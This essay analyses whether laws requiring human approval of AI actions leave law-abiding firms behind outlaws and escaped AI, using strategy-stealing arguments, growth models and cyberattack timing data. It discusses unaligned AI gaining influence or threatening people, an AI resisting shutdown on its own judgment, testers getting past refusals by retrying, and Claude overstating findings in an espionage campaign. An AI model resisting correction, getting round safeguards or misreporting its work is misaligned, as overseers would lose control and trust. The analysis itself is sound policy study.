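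Human fragility gives an opponent a different sort of advantage. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on, and people cannot make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complicated infrastructure. But he sees a lasting problem for any AI meant to do what a particular person wants, because its purpose makes sense only while that person is alive. In the extreme, people could go into cold storage until the danger passed, which he thinks would work but almost certainly will not be necessary.

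An opponent can also change what a person wants without killing them. Christiano proposes keeping people away from anyone who might manipulate them, but he expects many would refuse to live that way.

An approval rule makes both weaknesses worse. A criminal group that could not defeat a bank's AI might instead threaten the employee who approves its decisions, deceive him, or wait until he is ill. The bank can guard him and appoint a deputy, but it cannot isolate him completely, because he needs information about the decisions he approves, and some of it may come from the group.

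Christiano is less worried about recklessness. An actor who does not care whether the world survives can use profitable but dangerous technologies that careful actors avoid, but he thinks this matters little because it seems much easier to destroy the world on purpose than by accident. He adds that future technology could change this. A mandate has a mixed effect here. It widens the gap between careful and reckless actors, since careful ones must ask before they take risks. But a government requires approval for dangerous experiments because it does not want anyone to copy reckless actors.

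The last item on Christiano's list covers everything people care about besides long-run influence, including scruples about how to gain resources. An AI that cares only about the future might expand more ruthlessly than people would, or save more, perhaps enough to turn 1% of the world's resources into 10% of its influence. Christiano thinks most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he isn't confident.

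Carlsmith takes more seriously the danger that the most competitive strategy might involve a great deal of suffering, exploitation or tyranny, and that good people would not want to use it even to win. Liberal societies have done well over the past hundred years, but he thinks that is too small a sample to rule out a crueller strategy doing better. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, suggested that an unaligned AI might choose a cruel method so that people could not copy it. Christiano replied that it was unclear whether this was possible.

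Scruples and mandates both limit what people who accept them can do, but people feel the loss differently. Someone who refuses to torture doesn't wish he were free to do it. Most supporters of an approval rule want it because it prevents mistakes and catches misaligned systems, so they would have reason to give it up if it made them less safe overall. Only people who value human involvement for its own sake, as some evidently do in sentencing or medicine, would have reason to keep the rule even then.

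### When both sides have the same button

Dai has also argued that copying can fail even when both sides have exactly the same actions, if the total payoff is not fixed. His example is a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win and both may lose. The payoffs to each player are as follows.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

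A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender, which lets B win. If A presses the button, the game ends with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A passes, B presses and wins 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing its button. A loses despite having an identical button and moving first, because it would rather see B win than risk a disaster, and B has no such preference.

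The example depends on how much B's victory is worth to A. Suppose it is worth v instead of 2. A gets 1.8 from pressing and v from surrendering, so A surrenders only if v is more than 1.8, which is 60% of what A's own victory is worth. Two democracies racing to build powerful AI might well value each other's victory that highly, but people would hardly feel that way about an escaped AI system whose aims they found worthless. If v is 0, A presses and B never gets a turn. A is then no longer at a disadvantage, but there is a 40% chance that nobody wins.

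Now suppose a law bars A but not B from pressing the button. If v is 2, nothing changes, because A would have surrendered anyway. If v is 0, A's expected payoff falls from 1.8 to 0, and B presses instead and wins 60% of the time. A's restraint leaves the risk of disaster at 40%. In this game, A loses most from one-sided restraint when B's victory would be worst.

Christiano's list includes a similar case, in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% cannot copy the threat, since they would not want to carry it out. He has no strong view about how serious this problem is.

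Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI risk, accepts that copying can fail when people have not solved alignment. If they had, he thinks, the total would be nearly fixed for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, because the resources of space are what matter to such a person. Dai replies that colonisers may burn those resources in a race for new territory, and that a war could destroy them. In his simple model of the race, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each burns part of what it owns, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to what each burned. In equilibrium, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, keeps 0.25 and gains half of the new one, for a total of 0.75. If they had split the new galaxy evenly without racing, each would have had 1.

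In this model, copying preserves equality and wastes a quarter of the total. If a law limited one player to burning 0.1, the other's best response would be to burn about 0.22. The restrained player would end with about 0.72 instead of 0.75, and the other with about 0.97. Together they would waste less, but the restrained player's share of the total would fall from 50% to about 43%. Whether the limit does serious harm depends on what the other player does with its extra resources, because the relative loss matters more if it uses them to attack.

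Greenblatt doubts that the race would be this wasteful, because he expects that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources would be enough to send out enormous numbers of probes at nearly full speed. Dai grants that extra speed may soon stop being worthwhile, but thinks colonisers could still gain by sending more ships. The physics behind this dispute is unsettled. For competition between firms or states over the next few decades, it is more plausible that the total varies, since wars destroy wealth and trade creates it.

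### Strategies that an overseer cannot follow

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Dai raised an objection that bears more directly on mandates. Designers often want an AI system to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it or shut it down and does not pursue long-term plans against their wishes. Such a system follows its user's near-term aims. If the user does not see that a technology will be vital in 20 years, a corrigible system will defer to the user and not develop it, while an unaligned system that makes its own plans will.

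Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might see that his opponent was getting better positions, but he would not know what to do about it. His only hope would be to hand every move to an AI of his own that played only to win, ignoring his ideas about how to play. People who have to understand a strategy before using it can't copy one that is beyond their understanding.

Christiano replied that the aligned system would search for strategies as well as its rival did and draw on the same facts about how to gain influence, so it would not have to watch the rival and imitate it. He also interpreted near-term aims broadly. Without saying which business to start, a user could ask the system to make money and make sure she remains in control of it, or to acquire influence she can use later. If she expected other agents' resources to be more useful than her own, a system that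 did what she wanted would go after those resources too.

This answer relies on what Christiano calls preferences on reflection, roughly what a user would want after thinking it through with whatever help she needed. A user often cannot tell whether she is in control of a complicated situation, so an AI system that keeps her in control must go by what she would count as control if she understood the situation, even if she could not say so now.

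Dai pointed out that the system might resist its user's attempt to turn it off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that she would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano conceded that, to protect against errors, people might want to make systems accept correction in all cases, even when people would not prefer this on reflection.

An approval rule does something very like this by law, which defeats most of Christiano's reply. His system can compete because it may act on what its user would approve if she understood everything relevant. An approval rule instead requires the person on duty to agree at the time, with the understanding he has. California's rule on dismissals, for example, requires a person to corroborate an AI system's output with evidence, whatever an ideally informed manager would have concluded.

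AI could help the approver. Christiano has proposed designs in which other AI systems assist a person until she can judge a proposal as if she were as clever as they are. Dai distinguishes between understanding the reasons for an action and taking part in a procedure that scores it. If scoring is enough, approvers could approve strategies they could never have understood unaided. A law could allow this, but a manager who relied only on a second AI's score would probably not have corroborated anything in the Californian sense, and would be vulnerable if the second system were also misaligned.

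Suppose a law required a person to approve every move made by Dai's chess engine. If the approver accepted every move, she would win as often as the engine would alone, and her approval would only add delay. If she rejected every move she did not understand, she would often be choosing the move herself, and would lose to any opponent whose engine could play without approval. She could help by stopping an obviously broken engine, provided she could distinguish its errors from strong moves she did not understand.

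Business strategy is usually easier to follow than grandmaster chess. A manager who would never have thought of a cheaper way to cool a data centre can often see that it is cheaper once it is explained. Dai's objection therefore applies only to strategies that an approver cannot judge even with an explanation. It is unclear how many of the strategies open to an outlaw are that hard to judge. Fraud and theft mostly are not, but the number should grow as AI systems improve and their approvers do not.

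Christiano's reply holds up much better under an ownership rule, because the owner may tell a system to make money and keep her in control without having to follow each step. A standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a defined class of AI actions, falls somewhere in between. The person who gives it must understand the class but need not examine every action in it. She must also define the class before she knows what an outlaw will try, so a law-abiding system that discovers an unfamiliar strategy may have to wait while she decides whether to extend her permission.

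## How fast outlaws gain when everyone else keeps people involved

Christiano concedes that an unaligned AI could gain influence by saving more than people do. Suppose it controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on long-run influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99% that way. People then spend 9.9 units for every unit the AI spends, so the AI gets 1 part in 10.9, or about 9% of the influence.

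He regards this as a one-time advantage, after which copying works as before. Wei Dai replied that people could lose much of the universe's potential value even from a one-time advantage, and that he was not sure it would happen only once. The advantage would recur if it affected how much each side reinvests. If both sides earned 5% a year, but the AI reinvested all its earnings and people reinvested a tenth of theirs, the AI's resources would grow by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%. The AI's share of the total would rise from 1% to 10% in a little over 50 years and keep rising after that.

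Christiano was particularly worried about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time. An ownership rule might prevent some of those transfers. But a mandate that slows firms down also puts them at a recurring disadvantage, since a bank, for example, would have to wait for approval every year.

### How a small gap compounds

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, gives the example of two investment firms that start with $50 each. One triples its money every year and the other doubles it. The faster firm has 60% of the money after one year, 88% after five and 98% after ten. If this continued, it would end up with almost all the money, even if it had started with a much smaller share.

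The same calculation works for any two growth rates. Suppose that outlaws' resources grow at a yearly rate *a* and everyone else's at a rate *b*. After *t* years the first have multiplied by e^(*at*) and the second by e^(*bt*), where e is about 2.718. The outlaws' odds, meaning their share divided by everyone else's, have then multiplied by

e^(*at*) / e^(*bt*) = e^((*a* − *b*)*t*).

The difference *a* − *b* is the growth gap, *g*. For the two investment firms it is about 0.41, because e^0.41 is about 1.5.

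Outlaws who start with 1% of all resources have odds of 1/99. Reaching 10% raises their odds to 1/9, which is 11 times as high, and takes ln(11)/*g*, or about 2.4/*g* years. Reaching 50% raises their odds to 1, which is 99 times as high as at the start, and takes about 4.6/*g* years from the start.

| Growth gap per year | Outlaws' odds multiply each year by | Time from 1% to 10% | Time from 1% to 50% |
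|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 24 years | 46 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

At a gap of 0.1, the outlaws would still hold less than 3% after ten years, and a parliament would have decades to notice and change the law. At a gap of 2, it would have only months. The EU took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to postpone the duties it imposes on high-risk AI systems. In eight months at a gap of 2, outlaws who started with 10% of all resources would reach 30%.

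A smaller starting share delays outlaws much less when the gap is large. Outlaws who start with 0.1% instead of 1% need about 23 more years to reach 10% at a gap of 0.1, but only a little over one more year at a gap of 2.

A gap of 2 would be extraordinary, however. Even if a mandate stopped all growth among those who obeyed it, outlaws would have to multiply their resources more than sevenfold every year to create a gap that large. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, a mandate that halved growth would create a gap of 0.015, and outlaws growing at the old rate would need 160 years to get from 1% to 10%. The same mandate would be far more dangerous if AI let resources multiply by 2.7 every year, a continuous growth rate of 1, because halving that rate would create a gap of 0.5.

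The model assumes a constant gap. It also leaves out the possibility that a single fast attack settles the contest, or that the police take some resources back.

### Why the penalty rises as AI gets faster

A mandate puts those who follow it at a growing competitive disadvantage as AI improves, even if the people involved do the same amount of work as before. Suppose a job used to take people 100 hours. The law requires them to keep doing 10 of those hours, and AI does the rest. A rival who ignores the law gives the whole job to AI.

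| How much AI speeds up its part | Time with people doing a tenth | Time with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 hours (5.3 times faster) | 10 hours |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours (9.2 times faster) | 1 hour |
| 1,000 times | 10.1 hours (9.9 times faster) | 6 minutes |

With the slowest AI in the table, the rival finishes in about half the time the law-abiding firm takes. When AI is 100 times faster, the rival finishes in about an eleventh of the time, because the law-abiding firm spends 10 of its 10.9 hours waiting for people. No improvement in AI can make that firm more than ten times faster than it was originally. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

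The penalty depends heavily on how much work the law reserves for people. If the law required one hour of human work instead of ten, the firm would finish in about 2 hours with AI that was 100 times faster, and the rival's lead would shrink from elevenfold to twofold.

The rival's advantage also depends on whether it has to wait for something AI cannot speed up. Suppose that 10 of the original 100 hours went on a physical test, such as running an engine until it wears out. With AI that is 100 times faster at everything else, the law-abiding firm needs 20.8 hours and its rival needs 10.9. The rival finishes in about half the time, as it did with much slower AI. A mandate therefore puts law-abiding firms at the greatest disadvantage in work done entirely on computers.

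AI research is mostly work of that kind. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its researchers use AI agents, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as measures such as the amount of code researchers write.

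People can also reduce the delay by supervising several jobs at once. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight-hour day of human labour, and a growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at a time. A firm with a hundred separate jobs could hire enough people to keep them all moving, so the mandate would raise its wage bill rather than slow it down. Supervising jobs in parallel doesn't help when each job depends on the result of the last one, as when engineers repeatedly improve the same design.

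### What human involvement costs now

People still help AI succeed at many long tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for the tasks its researchers gave to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the latest six months of data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours.

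Researchers intervened because they wanted the work to succeed, not because a law required it. A rival that went without human help would presumably fail at some of the tasks where OpenAI's researchers stepped in, although OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI is also using its own AI to judge its own product. Still, its people choose the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. A law that required people to choose research projects would slow OpenAI very little today.

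The same report suggests what may happen when a rule does slow some of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models got 17.2% more, making up for about 85% of the drop. Firms bound by a mandate could likewise move their machines to work that it doesn't slow, though that work is probably worth less to them, or they would already have been doing it.

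Software review data measure the burden on people more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The target was for pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before the company adopts them. The company gave the researchers records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

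Monthly output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as the control group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers chose when to start, so the researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

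Reviewers could not keep up with this output. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers went from covering about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to adoption.

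If a law had held the company to its earlier review rate of 89%, people would have had to review about 30% more pull requests than they did. A company that has just doubled its output could probably manage that. But if the volume tripled again, the company would need three times as many reviewers, or each reviewer would have a third as much time per change.

The company seems to have lost little by reviewing less. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, though He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also consider this company close to a best case for AI, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

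Open-source developers are making similar choices without a company target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how people treat its work. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. These developers could have kept human reviewers but evidently found they could do without many of them, so a mandate to review everything would be a significant burden on them.

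### Where people improve the result

Involving a person can change the quality of the work as well as its speed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), so the average combination did better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI, whichever was better.

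Their 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI, had found much the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that this deficit vanished when the 2024 analysis was limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. Even so, the 2026 result, from almost entirely different experiments, suggests that newer AI had not solved the problem.

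The newer study also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied greatly between experiments. Most importantly for a mandate, the experiments tested particular tasks, so they don't show how much faster a company would grow without people.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) splits the 2024 results by whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One reason may be that people discount the AI's advice even when it is right.

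An approval rule has people make decisions, which AI often does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone significantly outperformed people alone at making decisions, while the two were more evenly matched at creating things. They also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. A rule that gave people the parts they do best could therefore sacrifice less performance than one that made them check every decision. Legislators would have to keep revising such a rule, because AI keeps getting better at those parts.

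Where people improve the result, the mandate doesn't burden a sensible firm, because it would have kept them anyway. The mandate could even help a firm whose managers overestimate AI and would otherwise dismiss people they need. But criminals can hire people too, and they are free to use them only where they help. An escaped AI system would find this harder because it would need people willing to work for it, whom it could perhaps find through the platforms where AI agents already advertise jobs.

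### How far behind outlaws' AI is

Criminals who want AI that no one can monitor will usually need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban customers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers lose these options permanently when they release a model's weights. Safeguards hardly hindered the institute's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers succeeded by asking again a few times.

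Open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed ones. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking, which matters more to a group that attacks banks. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models from 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3, the next version, was 6 to 7 months behind.

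Single tests can give a different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a test of finding known security flaws but trailed them on a test of exploiting flaws. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

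Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, which means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. It also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such trends often rest on a few models and may not last.

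A steady lag reduces the growth gap only while AI is speeding up growth. Outlaws with four-month-old capabilities would then grow at the rate everyone else could have reached four months earlier. Suppose AI raised the possible yearly growth rate by 0.3 every year. A four-month lag would lower outlaws' growth rate by 0.1, enough to cancel the gap in the first row of the growth table. This assumes law-abiding firms adopt new models immediately, so the real reduction in the gap is probably smaller.

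Some outlaws may not lag at all. A state can train its own models, and an escaped system might be the best model in existence when it escapes. But the system would fall behind as developers released better models, unless it could train a successor.

A lagging model can also be good enough for attackers. Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. Epoch AI found that, for about $1,000 per release, GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

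### Computing power and the costs of breaking the law

Outlaws can start without a data centre. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best AI by a year or less. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 per run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far into the network.

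Growing is more expensive. The median OpenAI researcher now uses over $600 of AI a day at list prices. Ten criminals who each used that much would spend $1.5 million over 250 working days, which a successful group could afford. A bank whose 10,000 employees did the same would spend $1.5 billion. To match that, the group would need to rent or buy computing power on a scale that is hard to hide.

Outlaws also lose many of the benefits of doing business openly. A bank can advertise, borrow and sign contracts that courts enforce, while an outlaw group can sell only to people willing to deal with criminals. It has to pay someone to launder its money, find hosting companies that ignore complaints, and accept that its partners may cheat it. These disadvantages vary widely in size, but they could cancel the advantage of having no mandate.

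Suppose a law-abiding firm grows at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the same business without people would grow at 0.5. An outlaw running the business without people pays a fifth of its earnings to launderers and loses 0.1 a year to closed accounts, dishonest partners and police seizures. The outlaw's growth rate is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the growth gap is zero. If the launderers took two fifths, the rate would be 0.2 and the gap −0.1, and the outlaw's odds would halve about every seven years.

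These costs would protect the law-abiding much less if AI made the economy grow very fast. The fixed annual loss cancels much of the outlaw's advantage in a slow economy, but it would be small compared with the advantage in a fast one. Suppose that full automation allowed a growth rate of 3 a year, while waiting for people held law-abiding firms to 1. With the same costs, the outlaw would grow at 3 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.3. The gap would be 1.3, and outlaws' share would rise from 1% to 10% in under two years.

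Growth by theft is also limited by the victims' wealth. A small group can double its money by robbing a few more banks. A group that held 10% of the world's resources would have to steal enormous sums every year to keep growing at that rate, and the banks would have less left to steal and more reason to guard it. Fast early growth by a criminal group is therefore weak evidence that it could reach 10%, unless it moved its money into productive businesses, where lost markets would hurt it most.

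Criminals may still adapt faster than their victims. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Much of that difference would exist without any mandate, because hospitals have patients to treat and old equipment to keep running. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

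A state that rejects the mandate avoids most of the disadvantages of operating illegally. It has its own banks, courts and hosting companies, and other countries may keep trading with it. It also starts with far more than 1% of the two sides' combined resources. If it started with 20%, it would reach half in about 14 years at a gap of 0.1, and in less than three at a gap of 0.5.

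## Attacks that are over before a person can approve a response

A small growth gap gives a parliament decades to change the law, but criminals might empty a bank's accounts in half an hour. If they do, it hardly matters that the bank was richer than they were and growing faster. A firm that needs approval for its daily work loses a little each time it waits, but a bank under attack may lose nothing if approval takes 20 minutes and everything if it takes 31.

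The bank's defence holds only if

time to detect + time to approve + time to respond < time the attacker needs.

The bank's wealth can't help much once the attack has begun, so the bank has to spend the money beforehand on faster detection, more approvers or a network that takes longer to rob.

### One analyst and forty alerts

In this invented example, an attack on a bank takes 30 minutes from the first break-in to the theft. The bank's AI detects the intruder after 5 minutes and requests permission to disconnect the affected computers, because the law requires a person to approve this. Approval takes 15 minutes, 10 for the request to reach the analyst on duty and 5 for her to examine it. Disconnecting the computers takes 1 more minute, so the bank stops the attack after 21 minutes, 9 minutes before the theft.

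Now suppose that 40 alerts an hour reach the analyst, nearly all of them false, and she can clear 12 an hour. After an hour, 28 are waiting, so the next one waits about 2 hours 20 minutes before she opens it. If that alert is the real one, the thieves will have finished nearly two hours before she sees it.

Four analysts could clear 48 alerts an hour, but alerts arrive in bunches. Standard queueing formulas, which assume random arrivals and widely varying examination times, imply that about one alert in five would still wait longer than the 9 minutes the bank has to spare. With five analysts, fewer than one in fifty would wait that long. Staffing five desks day and night takes at least 21 full-time employees, which a large bank can afford but a small hospital probably cannot. Attackers can also lengthen the queue by setting off alerts elsewhere in the network. At 400 alerts an hour, the bank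 would need 34 analysts just to keep up.

Even without the approval rule, the bank needs 6 minutes to respond, so it would lose to a 5-minute attack either way. With the rule, it also loses to attacks that take between 6 and 21 minutes, or up to about two and a half hours if there is a queue. How much the rule matters therefore depends on how many real attacks fall within those ranges.

### How fast intruders move

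Most of the figures come from security companies, which sell faster defences and mainly see attacks serious enough for a victim to call for help.

CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and their first move to other parts of the network. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike calls 65% faster than the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one case the intruders began copying data out within four minutes. A bank that needs 5 minutes to detect an intruder would not have stopped either of those two, with or without a mandate.

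Theft usually takes longer than breakout. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases that the team's investigators handled in 2025. Half of the intruders needed two days or more to steal data, but the fastest quarter needed 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes the year before. The invented bank's 21 minutes would be quick enough for most of these cases, but the fastest quarter of intruders would have the data before the bank's queue of two and a half hours cleared.

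Detecting an intruder often takes much longer than approving a response. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders in the cases Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2025 had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11. For espionage the median was 122 days. A bank that takes two weeks to notice an intruder gains little by saving 15 minutes on approval. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Unit 42 found preventable gaps in more than 90% of its cases. For many organisations, closing those gaps would help more than an exemption from an approval rule.

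Approval will matter more as detection improves, and people already have less time for it in some attacks. Criminal groups often specialise, so one breaks in and another takes over to demand a ransom. In 2022 the median time before the second group took over was more than 8 hours, according to Kutscher, so a person who saw the first intrusion typically had a working day to approve a response. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools as it breaks in.

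Human investigators are slow by comparison. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, security teams took about 75 minutes on average to investigate an alert. Teams that used AI said it cut this time by about a third, which would still leave 50 minutes. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, says that large organisations face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two thirds of security teams cannot keep pace. In many organisations, nearly half the alerts are never investigated. At 75 minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 3,750 hours a day, or about 470 eight-hour shifts. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different surveys, but it suggests a workload much larger than the invented analyst's queue.

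Sorting alerts before a person sees them shortens the queue, and a rule that a person must approve responses need not forbid it. SecurityBrief reports that CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service reduces about 14 million possible signs of attack a day to some 36,000 customer alerts a year, or roughly one alert for every 140,000 signs. An analyst can handle far more attacks this way, as long as the sorting doesn't discard real ones.

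Many firms require a person to approve their AI's responses to attacks, although no law makes them. In an undated survey by the security company Darktrace, 70% of security professionals said their AI could act with a person's approval, while only 14% let it take some remedial action alone. If those figures are roughly right, an approval rule would change little for most firms now. It would matter more later if attackers became faster and the rule stopped firms from automating their responses.

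Defenders also often survive missing the deadline. Among extortion victims in Unit 42's data who paid, the median payment was $500,000, or 0.26% of estimated annual revenue. Losses of that size resemble the gradual losses in the growth model more than a final defeat. About 41% of victims could restore their systems from backups without paying. But attackers damaged backups in 26% of extortion cases, and some losses are much larger. CrowdStrike attributes a $1.46 billion cryptocurrency theft to a group linked to North Korea.

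### How few people an attack needs

Speed matters more if one person can run many attacks at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group the company calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

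The group kept people in the loop though no law required it. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack or deciding which stolen data to keep. In Anthropic's two examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took the AI 1 to 4 hours, and 5 to 20 minutes on one that took it 2 to 6 hours, or about one minute of human time for every 25 minutes of AI time. Approval was little burden for the attackers because they could choose when to attack and have someone ready, whereas the bank's analyst cannot choose when the alert arrives.

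The attackers also had good reason to check the AI's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though that judgement concerns models from 2025. One critic, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, thought AI probably lowered the attackers' labour costs without fundamentally changing cyberattacks, and that defenders might gain more from it because they have better data. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot easily check.

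The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run controlled tests of how far AI can get alone in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

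These networks were small and poorly protected, and no one was defending them. The models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack without a person directing each step, but not that it could beat a bank's defences. Realistic tests with defences have had more mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI systems could complete some attack tasks on networks like those businesses use, but that their results varied greatly between runs and that under defensive pressure they left warning signs that a defender could detect. More capable models have appeared since both sets of tests.

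An attacker who needs fewer people can also try more victims. Unit 42 says AI lets criminals probe hundreds of targets in parallel and concentrate on those that look weak. AI also reduces the skill they need. In one Unit 42 case, an extortionist had stolen data but had no plan for demanding money, so he had an AI write the threat and recorded himself reading it, visibly drunk.

### Weapons

Armed forces face the same timing problem, sometimes with much less time. A missile flying low over the sea may reach a ship within a minute or two of coming into view. If a person had to investigate each missile in a large salvo, the ship would be lost.

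US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons to strike without a person approving each attack. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Because the directive is department policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

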